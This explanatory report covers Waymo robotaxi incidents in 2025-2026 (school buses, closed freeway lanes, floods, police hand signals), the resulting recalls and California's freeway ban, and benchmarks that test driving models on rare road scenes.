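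The software also had to decide how far to trust the answer. Suppose the car's own sensors gave a 90% probability that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals would be active in 900, and agents would wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. In the other 100, they would correctly answer "No" in 98. The signals would therefore still be active in 18 of the 116 scenes where agents answered "No", or about 16%. If driving past active signals carries a loss of 100 and waiting unnecessarily a loss of 1, the car should stay where it is even after a "No". It could wait for the bus to move or send the question again.

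This calculation assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the car's, and nobody outside Waymo knows what probabilities the car had computed. If the car had computed that the signals were probably inactive, one "No" might have been enough, but its perception system would then have performed badly in good conditions. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the account in March. It had announced its investigation in January, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one two days after this one that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

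### The federal recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. It can lead to another recall, but opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the earlier recall failed.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's opening document as referring to "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA treated the totals as confidential. It separately listed eight traffic citations from the Austin district, which is hard to reconcile with the district's own count. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA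 will also investigate what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". It also said that it would answer the agency's questions and that it supported further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that changes over time, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026).

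Without the totals, it is hard to tell how much the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and some 35 school weeks then passed before the query opened. Assuming that release caused all the earlier incidents, and the later ones only just outnumbered them, the weekly rate fell by about three quarters if the later incidents were spread evenly over the 35 weeks. But if they stopped in March, when the citations did, they all occurred within about 13 school weeks, and the weekly rate that winter was less than a third below the earlier rate. If Waymo's reply is a good guide to the incidents as well, it suggests that the November fix did rather little and that something the company did later helped more.

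Citations are an imperfect measure of violations, because police or a school district must notice each one and act on it. The first known event, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation. The eight months since March also include the summer holidays. The count also depends on fleet size, since more cars meet more buses.

### Perception, priorities or advice

When a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus, its sensors and software may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, the software may have recognised them but given another rule priority, or a remote worker may have given the car bad advice.

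The evidence that Waymo's cars recognised stopped school buses but prioritised the wrong rule is strongest for autumn 2025. A car that brakes for a bus and then drives off has probably recognised it, and Waymo attributed the behaviour to a specific software release and pair of rules. This is Waymo's own account, but a company has little reason to invent a planning software fault to hide a camera fault, since it would have to report either. Wrong priorities explain the incidents after November only if the fix was incomplete.

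Poor perception is a more likely explanation for the Atlanta video. A car approaching from the right side of a bus cannot easily see the stop arm on the left or the red lights, which face forwards and backwards. But the car passed close to the bus's extended crossing arm, a barrier at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. A human driver would probably have understood from the children and the crossing arm that the bus was unloading, even without seeing the lights. On East Oltorf Street, the question to the remote agent suggests that the software was uncertain about something it should have been able to detect.

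Bad advice certainly contributed on 12 January, because the car stopped before it received the answer and moved afterwards. Whether it contributed to many other incidents is unknown. NHTSA had already considered the possibility almost six weeks earlier, when it sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The letter asked what criteria the software and the remote agents used to determine whether a car could pass a stopped school bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance in each incident and the paths the software had predicted for other road users and planned for the car.

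Those records could distinguish the three causes. If perception failed, they would show no bus or no active signals. If the priorities were wrong, they would show active signals and a plan to move anyway. If the advice was wrong, they would contain a question and a mistaken answer. One incident can have several causes, as the one on 12 January probably did. That car would have depended just as much on the agent's "No" even if its priorities had been fixed.

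### How often people pass school buses

Axios reported that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, but the company did not include those rates in its filing.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In a 2019 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, 130,963 bus drivers in 39 states reported 95,319 illegal passes on a single day, or about 0.73 per bus. At that rate, there would be more than 17 million over a 180-day school year.

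This figure counts passes per bus, but a fair comparison needs the share of encounters in which a driver fails to stop. If each bus makes 30 stops a day and meets five vehicles legally required to stop at each one, it has 150 encounters a day, and roughly one in 200 would end in an illegal pass. At the same rate, the 24 incidents in Austin would correspond to about 4,900 encounters, or 55 on each of roughly 90 school days. Waymo's Austin cars did better than human drivers on this measure if they met more stopped buses than that, and worse if they met fewer. The assumed number of vehicles per stop could be several times too high or too low, which would move this threshold by the same factor. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which would provide the number of encounters needed for Waymo's side of the comparison.

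The five human drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street are a poor sample of how people drive around stopped school buses. The NTSB examined that stop because a Waymo car had passed the bus, and it did not report how many drivers stopped and waited. The last of the five may also have passed the bus only because the Waymo car in front did.

Even if Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses at the same rate as human drivers, their passes would not necessarily be as dangerous. Waymo argued that its cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, and it reported no collisions related to the fault. A pass by one of its cars may therefore be less dangerous than one by a distracted driver. But in one Austin incident, according to Claims Journal, the car stopped briefly and then went on while a student was crossing the street, and a car has little time to stop for a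 child who steps out from behind a bus, whatever its sensors. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence, because Austin and Atlanta had counted only 33 incidents by January 2026. Even if one pass in 11 led to a collision, the chance of seeing none in 33 would be about 4%. The real risk is surely much lower than that, but 33 incidents alone are too few to show how much lower.

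## Closed lanes, flooded roads and police directions, 2026

A school bus signals with standard flashing lights, but road crews and police officers close roads with whatever suits the site, such as signs, cones, a weaving patrol car or a raised hand. A flood can close a road without any signal. In 2026 Waymo's cars had trouble with all of these. The company filed four recalls as a result, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

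### How a row of cones closes a lane

A freeway work zone usually begins with warning signs. A flashing arrow board then directs drivers out of the lane, a slanting row of cones gradually closes it, and a straight row runs alongside the work. Concrete barriers can physically stop a car, but crews need heavy equipment to place them, so for one night's work they usually put out cones, which a car can drive through.

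US federal guidance allows cones on a 65-mph road to be up to 20 metres apart where the lane narrows and up to 40 metres apart along the closed stretch, though states can require closer spacing. A cone is roughly 36 cm wide at its base, so at the wider spacing the cones fill about 1% of the line they mark, and each gap is about eight times as long as a car. An occupancy network, which estimates only what space is filled, would correctly mark the gap as empty. Drivers treat the row as a line because they know somebody put it there to keep them out.

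Crews leave some gaps in a line of cones on purpose, where an exit is still in use or where their own trucks need to get in. Other gaps appear when a passing lorry knocks a cone over. If the cones stand 40 metres apart and one gap measures 80 metres, a self-driving car can't tell from the distance alone which of these has happened. The truck entrance is the hardest to interpret because only some vehicles may use it.

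### Thirteen entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo had offered freeway rides only since November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a freeway construction zone, and this happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo describes the zones as "pre-planned" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so someone knew about the closures before any car reached the ramps.

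A ramp-closure sign takes more interpretation than a stop sign. It may name a ramp and list dates and hours, so the car has to match the name to its own route and check the time. The car passes the sign within seconds. The closed road beyond it may look easier to drive than usual because the closure has removed the traffic.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the separating cones into closed freeway lanes where crews were working. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

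None of the 13 events caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. They were still dangerous because the cars could drive "at speed" through places where people work on foot. The Next Web reports that one rider expected to die and that Waymo offered three free rides. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple in San Francisco whose car accelerated through a construction zone in May while police pursued it.

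The five entries in one day and seven in another resemble the case of the towed pickup in Phoenix, which two Waymo cars hit within minutes of each other because they ran the same software. A fleet operator can also use the link between its cars to warn all the others away after one makes a mistake. Waymo did not publish the times of the seven Bay Area entries, so it is unclear whether it had a chance to do this.

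The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April. The committee's first listed meeting came nine days and five further events later, although Koopman acknowledged that Waymo had not disclosed whether anyone began earlier. He also counted the April measures as the company's third quick fix to be followed by more incidents, after its fixes for floods and school buses. This second criticism is a little weaker, because the April events involved signs at ramps and the May events involved gaps between cones, so the April measures may have worked on the problem they were meant for.

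### Two causes that are hard to separate

Waymo gave two causes in the filing. One was "failing to recognize the construction zone". The other was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which means the software moved into a closed lane to avoid something else. Waymo did not identify the other hazards, which could have been slow vehicles, debris or the work vehicles.

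For Phoenix, Waymo mentioned only a failure to recognise the ramp signs. For the Bay Area, it joined the two causes with "and/or" and did not specify which applied to each of the seven cars. Transport Topics attributed the Bay Area entries to the wrong priorities alone, which is more than the filing supports.

The "and/or" may be more than legal caution, because the two causes blend in some planners. Suppose a car can stay in its lane near a hazard, at a penalty of 12 (an invented number), or move through the cones. The penalty for moving is the probability that the lane is closed multiplied by the penalty for driving in a closed lane.

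| Software | Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty for a closed lane | Penalty for moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 95% | 20 | 19 | Stay |
| Recognises the closure poorly | 40% | 20 | 8 | Move |
| Has the wrong priorities | 95% | 10 | 9.5 | Move |
| Has a mild form of both faults | 70% | 16 | 11.2 | Move |

In the last row, correcting either fault would have kept the car out of the closed lane. Raising the probability to 95% gives a penalty of 15.2 for moving, and raising the penalty for a closed lane to 20 gives 14. Two engineers who each replayed the scene with a different correction could therefore reach different conclusions about the cause.

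The faults still need different repairs. More examples of cones and signs would help the car in the second row but not the one in the third, which already puts the probability that the lane is closed at 95%. That car resembles the ones that recognised a stopped school bus and then drove on to get out of its way. The cars in both rows would also benefit from a third option, braking and staying behind the hazard, though braking hard on a freeway is also dangerous.

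### The June repair

On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems that could operate on freeways without a driver. The software update made the cars better at recognizing freeway construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let its remote assistance staff do more for a car that had entered one.

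Slowing down is a useful addition because the car can do it without being sure that a lane is closed. Software might need a 50% probability of a closure before it rules out a lane, but slow down at 20%. A car that wrongly entered a work zone would then at least pass the workers more slowly. The drawback is that cars would sometimes slow unnecessarily on open freeways, the phantom braking that Tesla drivers complained about.

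Accounts differ on when Waymo made the repair. When the recall became public on 17 June, The Next Web and Koopman both described the remedy as unfinished. Waymo's amended filing of 2 July is a better source, and it says the company began updating its cars on 16 June. Freeway driving started to resume on 25 June, and the last car received the software by 29 June. Waymo presumably returned updated cars to freeways first, but it did not say so.

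### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again within about three months. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the company's next closed-lane recall, 26E086, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also described an event with three cars, but dated it 5 November. It said, as reported in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), that the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. These are probably different cars from the three on 9 November, because Wilkins, who quotes the recall filing, places the filing's three entries a few days after a software update on 6 November. The Burlingame cars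 entered the closure before that update and would belong among the first eight incidents.

If so, the sequence counts against both of Waymo's repairs. All 11 incidents followed the June remedy, and three followed an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The June remedy may still have helped, since nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars passed correctly. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company attributed the recall to unusual circumstances, but 11 incidents in 40 days is about two a week, too many to treat each as a rare event.

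Waymo said the fault meant a car may enter a closed lane "and continue driving" in it. Entering the lane and continuing along it are separate mistakes. A person who misreads the cones usually notices within seconds, on seeing a parked road roller or a worker in a bright vest, and slows down or stops. The June software was supposed to slow a car that had made the same error.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

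On 6 November a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers. The officers were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with an accident.

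A patrol car can close a road by weaving across its lanes. At any moment it occupies only one lane, so a planner that considers only the current positions of vehicles will find a way past. To detect the closure, a planner has to track the patrol car's movement over several seconds.

A patrol car's lights are also ambiguous. A driver normally pulls over for a patrol car coming up from behind, and changes lanes or slows for one parked at the roadside. During a traffic break, the driver has to keep moving slowly and stay behind the patrol car. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before meeting one, but guessed that an officer swerving with the lights on did not want to be passed. A self-driving car that classified the patrol car as an ordinary slow, erratic vehicle might reasonably try to pass it. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software made that mistake or a different one.

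### California's freeway ban

The DMV restricted Waymo on 11 November, and the news broke on 17 November. The agency called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. It also noted that the latest entries came despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

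The order applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore can't test a fix on a California freeway in an empty car, but it presumably still can with a person at the wheel, since the order concerns driverless vehicles.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway driving in five areas. Of these, the order applied only to the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. The other three were Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Hogan dates the nationwide pause to Wednesday 18 November, but Associated Press and ABC News had already quoted Waymo's announcement the day before. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*,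 counts this as the second halt of the year in California. Waymo's June filing shows that the company had also restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events in April, but it doesn't give the extent of that restriction.

To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions". ABC News reports that this requires evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The published conditions set no numerical threshold, such as a maximum rate of entries per thousand closures, so the department will have to judge how much evidence is enough. Waymo filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. On 30 November it was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as a temporary measure.

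### Slowing down for deep water

The flood recall began with one empty car in San Antonio, Texas, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather, the car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the fault is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a "potentially untraversable flooded lane". The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

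"Flooded" is as vague as "safe distance", since water on a road can be anything from a film to a metre deep. The US National Weather Service warns that 30 cm of rushing water can carry away most cars and 60 cm can carry away SUVs and trucks. The word "untraversable" is more helpful because it refers to what the vehicle can do, and a lorry might get through water that a taxi could not.

The car also can't directly measure how deep the water is. Its cameras record the surface, and few of its laser pulses return from the road underneath. A detailed map could help if it included the height of the dry road. If the lowest point of the road is 50 cm below the water's edge detected by the car, and the water is still, the water there is about 50 cm deep. This method fails if the flood has washed part of the road away.

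Slowing down for a puddle reduces the risk of skidding, but it doesn't solve the problem of deep water when the software is unsure whether to drive on or stop. A car that keeps going at 15 mph ends up in the water just as surely as one going 40. Depth and speed are matters of degree, but the car either enters the water or doesn't, so the software has to turn its estimate into a yes or a no before the car reaches the edge.

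The right threshold for stopping depends partly on the road. Suppose that driving into untraversable water carries a loss of 50, and that stopping unnecessarily carries a loss of 1 on a quiet street and 5 on a fast road, where another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The car should then stop if the probability that the water is untraversable exceeds 2% on the quiet street or 10% on the fast road. At 5%, it would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road. This is defensible if the estimated probability is accurate, but dangerous if it is too low.

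A faster car also has to decide from further away. Braking comfortably at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and 21 metres from 25 mph. From 53 metres away, a flood may look like a wet patch. Either effect might explain why the fault was limited to faster roads, but Waymo left the cause blank in the filing.

Waymo responded on the day of the event by restricting when and where every affected car could drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noting that the final remedy was still in development and requiring Waymo to file a description of it later.

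Restricting the cars based on the forecast was quicker than teaching them to judge water depth, and mistakes in setting the restriction do less harm. Waymo still has to set a limit on forecast rain, which is as arbitrary as a limit on water depth. But if that limit is too cautious, Waymo loses some fares, whereas a car that misjudges the depth may lose control. The restriction doesn't protect cars from floods that the forecast misses, such as one caused by a burst water main.

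### When the officer is out of sight

On 19 November, after a collision, Waymo also filed a recall over manual traffic control, in which a police officer or another emergency worker directs vehicles at a junction by hand. According to Claims Journal, the Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers summarises the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the officer had presumably told the car to wait. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall, as it had with the towed pickup and the school buses.

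One plausible explanation is that the software responded only to what it could currently detect. While it detected the officer, the officer's signal overrode the traffic light, as it does in law. When a bus or a pedestrian came between them, the software no longer detected the officer, so it went back to the ordinary rules and may have had a green light. Uber's software made a similar error in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history. Waymo has not published enough to confirm this explanation.

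A person knows that an officer who disappears behind a bus is almost certainly still there. The officer's last signal remains in force for some time, and a simple model helps show how long a car should rely on it. If the officer gives a new signal at random moments, on average once every 30 seconds, the chance that the old signal still holds after the officer has been out of sight for t seconds is e^(−t/30).

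| Seconds out of sight | Chance that the officer has given no new signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 30 | 37% |
| 60 | 14% |

A car that sets off three seconds after losing sight of a "stop" signal will therefore disobey the officer nine times out of ten. Even after a minute, there is a one-in-seven chance that the order still stands and that the officer has sent other traffic across the junction. No time limit short enough to be practical makes it safe to go based on elapsed time alone. A "go" signal should expire much sooner. After three seconds there is a 10% chance that the officer has stopped the car's lane and released another, so a car that has not yet entered the junction should check for crossing traffic before it moves.

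It would be better for a "stop" instruction to end after a specific event than after a set time. Texas law already does this for drivers waiting at a stopped school bus. For an officer's instruction, the event could be a new signal, or the officer walking away or getting into a patrol car. Other vehicles setting off from the same lane are weaker evidence, as the five human drivers who passed the bus on East Oltorf Street showed. If the officer leaves while hidden from view, the car may never detect the event, so it needs another way to end the wait, such as asking remote assistance.

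Road closures raise the same problem. A car sees a ramp-closure sign for a few seconds, but the sign applies to the whole closed stretch beyond it. Cones can be as far as 40 metres apart, and a car that treats the gaps between them as open will eventually enter the closed area through one. A traffic break lasts until the patrol car pulls aside or turns off its lights, even if a lorry hides the patrol car for half a minute.

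Hogan raises two further difficulties that a longer memory would not solve. First, the person waving a car through a red light may not be an officer, in which case the car should perhaps never have accepted the instruction. Second, a real officer may direct traffic along a detour that leads onto a freeway. Since 11 November, this has been a norm conflict for driverless Waymos in California, because they can't obey both the officer and the DMV's order.

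## Tests of driving models on rare road scenes

Waymo discovered on public freeways that its software would drive between cones into a closed lane. Finding such faults offline is safer, so researchers collect recordings of unusual road scenes and run driving software on them. Some tests check only whether the software detects an object it wasn't trained to recognise. Others check whether it can describe the scene or plan a path through it.

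### Noticing an object without a name for it

The simplest method computes an anomaly score by subtracting the probability of the classifier's most likely class from one. The sofa that a three-class model classified as a vehicle with 84% probability would score 0.16. A threshold of 0.1 would flag it, along with any ordinary car whose probability fell to 85% because rain blurred the image. A threshold of 0.2 would flag neither.

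A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it can make the same subtraction at each one and produce a map on which unfamiliar things should stand out. The raw map is noisy because confidence also drops at the edges of familiar things, such as kerbs. Researchers therefore often train the network on street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that this teaches it to spot odd textures rather than objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone looks the same whether it is at the roadside, where it is harmless, or in the lane, where it is a hazard. To address this, they placed ordinary roadside objects on the road in more than 6,000 training images.

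Software can also look for filled space, as Tesla's occupancy network does. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) divides the area around the car into small cubes and estimates from camera images what fills each one. This method misses hazards that fill no space above the road, such as a flood or a missing manhole cover, and it can pick up objects that hardly matter, such as a drifting plastic bag.

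### Average precision and false alarms

A simplified image might have ten pixels, three of which show a fallen box. The detector ranks the pixels by anomaly score, and the box pixels come first, third and sixth.

Average precision (AP) measures how well the detector ranks unfamiliar pixels above ordinary ones. At each box pixel in the ranking, we calculate the share of pixels ranked so far that belong to the box. This gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 72%. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

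The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Lower is better. With only three box pixels, the detector has to catch all three to reach 95%. Three of the seven ordinary pixels rank above the lowest-ranked box pixel, so FPR95 is 43%.

Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms, because unfamiliar objects fill little of a real image. If the box fills 1,000 of an image's million pixels, an FPR95 of 1% means the detector flags 950 box pixels and 9,990 ordinary ones. Both measures also count pixels rather than objects. If a sofa fills 9,600 pixels and a brick fills 400, a detector can catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels and miss the brick entirely. *OoDDINO* (2025), which describes another detector, therefore adds measures that count whole objects.

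### Scores since 2019

*Fishyscapes* (2019) introduced the first public benchmark of this kind for city driving and found that anomaly detection was "far from solved even for ordinary situations". One part adds objects digitally to street scenes, and another, Lost & Found, contains small real obstacles on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan followed in 2021 with one track for unfamiliar things anywhere in a scene and one for obstacles on the road. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), "unfamiliar" in the first track means outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street images. CODA (2022) tests detectors that draw boxes around objects, and a later version, CODA-LM, tests models that describe objects in words.

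The table compares early results with the best results that recent papers report for methods published in 2025 and 2026. The early Lost & Found result comes from HyperAI's *Anomaly Detection On Fishyscapes L F*, which credits it to the benchmark's own team. The early SegmentMeIfYouCan results are for a 2022 method.

| Test | Early AP | Early FPR95 | Recent AP | Recent FPR95 | Recent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
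| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 10% | 22% | 94% | 0.5% | PixOOD |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, whole scene | 49% | 41% | 97% | 2.5% | LARAD |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 5% | 13% | 95% | 0.05% | OoDDINO |

The progress is large, but a detector that does well on one test can do badly on another, and a developer cannot know in advance which test a new city will resemble. On the whole-scene track, PixOOD flags 54% of ordinary pixels when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones (a measure called FPR95). LARAD leads that track but reaches only 78% AP on Lost & Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

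Claims to hold a record also need checking. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 75% on Lost & Found and calls it the highest of any method, but *OoDDINO* had reported 93% a year earlier. The two papers may have tested on different parts of the dataset.

### Waymo's rare driving segments

A car also has to choose a path. End-to-end models learn to do this directly from camera images, and some, called vision-language-action models, build on a network that already handles pictures and text. Waymo published a test for these models in 2025. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, covering road works, cyclists losing control, debris and other rare events. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* includes examples of a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving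 against traffic at 70 mph.

The team searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs to estimate how rare such scenes are. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* gives 0.003%, which does not fit these figures.) At the 0.03% rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles.

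The model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It has to plan the next five seconds. For each test scene, people have rated three possible paths from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A plan earns the rating of the path it matches if it stays within a set tolerance, which above about 25 mph is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Outside the tolerance, the score falls quickly:

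score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the error divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction that ratio is larger. Suppose that after three seconds a plan is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, and after five seconds it is within tolerance. It scores 6.3 at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 8.2. This average is the Rater Feedback Score, which cannot fall below 4, even if the plan turns right when every rated path turns left.

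Poutine, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, won the 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99 (*Poutine*, 2025). *DriveMA* (2026) raised the best score for a vision-language-action model to 8.08. The highest published score is 8.11, from *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose planner has no language model. The planner proposes 64 paths from a coarse view of the scene, then examines the camera images in detail along the strip of road that each path would cover. It scored 8.07 on the validation scenes, compared with 7.98 when it used all the image detail for every path and 7.71 when it used random parts of the images for each path.

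A model can reach these averages and still fail badly in some scenes. One that scored 9 in 82% of scenes and 4 in the rest would also average 8.1. The smaller of two *DriveMA* models scored 8.06 overall but only 7.25 on a set of hand-picked difficult scenes. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the rated paths either kept to the lane or changed lanes, but the model drove fast between the two. A car makes the same mistake when it creeps forward because it cannot tell whether a waving arm means "come" or "stop".

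Top scores on the benchmark may also have little room left to rise. An early version of *Poutine* scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, nearly as high as the score for the recorded driving that Waymo treats as expert. A gap of 0.03 between two leading models is therefore weak evidence about which one would be safer on the road.

The car never drives the planned path in this test, so an early mistake cannot put it in a worse position for the next decision. Xu and colleagues chose this design because simulating realistic camera images takes too many resources. Sun and colleagues also tested their planner in Bench2Drive, a simulator where each decision affects what happens next. It succeeded on only 45% of 220 short routes, though that was the best success rate in their comparison.

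### An independent test from Karlsruhe

For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) built a test without Waymo's data. Their team, based mainly in Karlsruhe, spent two years recording 1,000 scenes of road closures, accidents, bad weather and other uncommon situations. The test scores a model's plan by comparing it with reference paths for several manoeuvres. Plans that ignore the instruction or go at the wrong speed score from about 3 to 5.

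Many of the models generate reasoning text before they generate a plan. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the plan included every steering and acceleration action described in that text.

| Model | Type | Mean score | Text and plan fully agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | End-to-end, no written reasoning | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | End-to-end, no written reasoning | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA | Driving model with reasoning | 3.13 | 29% |
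| Alpamayo 2 | Driving model with reasoning | 5.06 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | 33% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better. Most of them did, but AutoVLA scored below both of the older end-to-end models shown. Even Alpamayo 2, the best model tested, averaged about 5, which means its typical plan still had a clear flaw.

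In one scene, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed ahead and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its planned path went straight on at the same speed. Across the models tested, the text and the planned path disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenes. This measure is strict because a mismatch in any one of four actions counts as a disagreement. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of its stated actions on average. At that rate, all four would match only 10% of the time if they were independent.

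When a driving model's stated actions disagreed with its planned path, the stated actions were usually right. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of a car's motion to convert these actions into a path, which typically scored better than the planned one. Some models therefore seem to identify the right action but plan a path that doesn't follow it, similar to the Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove past it.

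### Describing the hazard

DashBench tests whether a model can explain what is wrong in a scene. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) showed 25 models 16 frames from each of 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions, near misses and other rare events. Another language model judged whether each answer identified the right hazard, cause and timing. Its verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of answers.

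GPT-5 did best. When asked whether a clip contained anything unusual or dangerous, it answered yes 98% of the time, but its explanation was right in only 47% of clips. Every clip contained such an event, so a program that always answered yes would score 100%. When asked only for a detailed description, GPT-5 mentioned the hazard in 31% of clips. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and the runner-up, Gemini 3 Flash, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

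Some answers described the road fluently but left out the hazard. Others invented vehicles or reported a collision as a near miss. Poor video sampling explains only a small part of these errors. In clips with a brief hazard, taking all 16 frames from the few seconds when it occurred raised GPT-5's average over five prompts from 34% to 38%.

### Does broad pretraining supply common sense?

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* argues that no driving dataset can cover every rare situation, but that pretraining on general images and text can give a driving model the kind of broad knowledge of the world that helps people make sense of a sofa in the street. It also warns that too much specialised training afterwards can erase this knowledge.

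The Karlsruhe test is good evidence for the first claim. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, general-purpose models with no special training for driving, outscored UniAD and DMAD, which were built only for driving. Broad pretraining also helps with detection. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added features from a vision-language model to an existing detector and raised its AP on Lost & Found from 46% to 70%.

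The evidence that driving training erases a model's general knowledge is mixed. In DashBench, the best of seven models with specialised driving training, LLaVA-OV-RS, averaged 10%, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model of similar size, averaged 18%. But most of the seven started from older or weaker models. The fairest comparison is probably between LLaVA-OV-RS, which had extra training on road videos, and the related general model LLaVA-OV-1.5, which averaged only 4%. However, the training videos for LLaVA-OV-RS came from a collection that also supplied some of the test clips.

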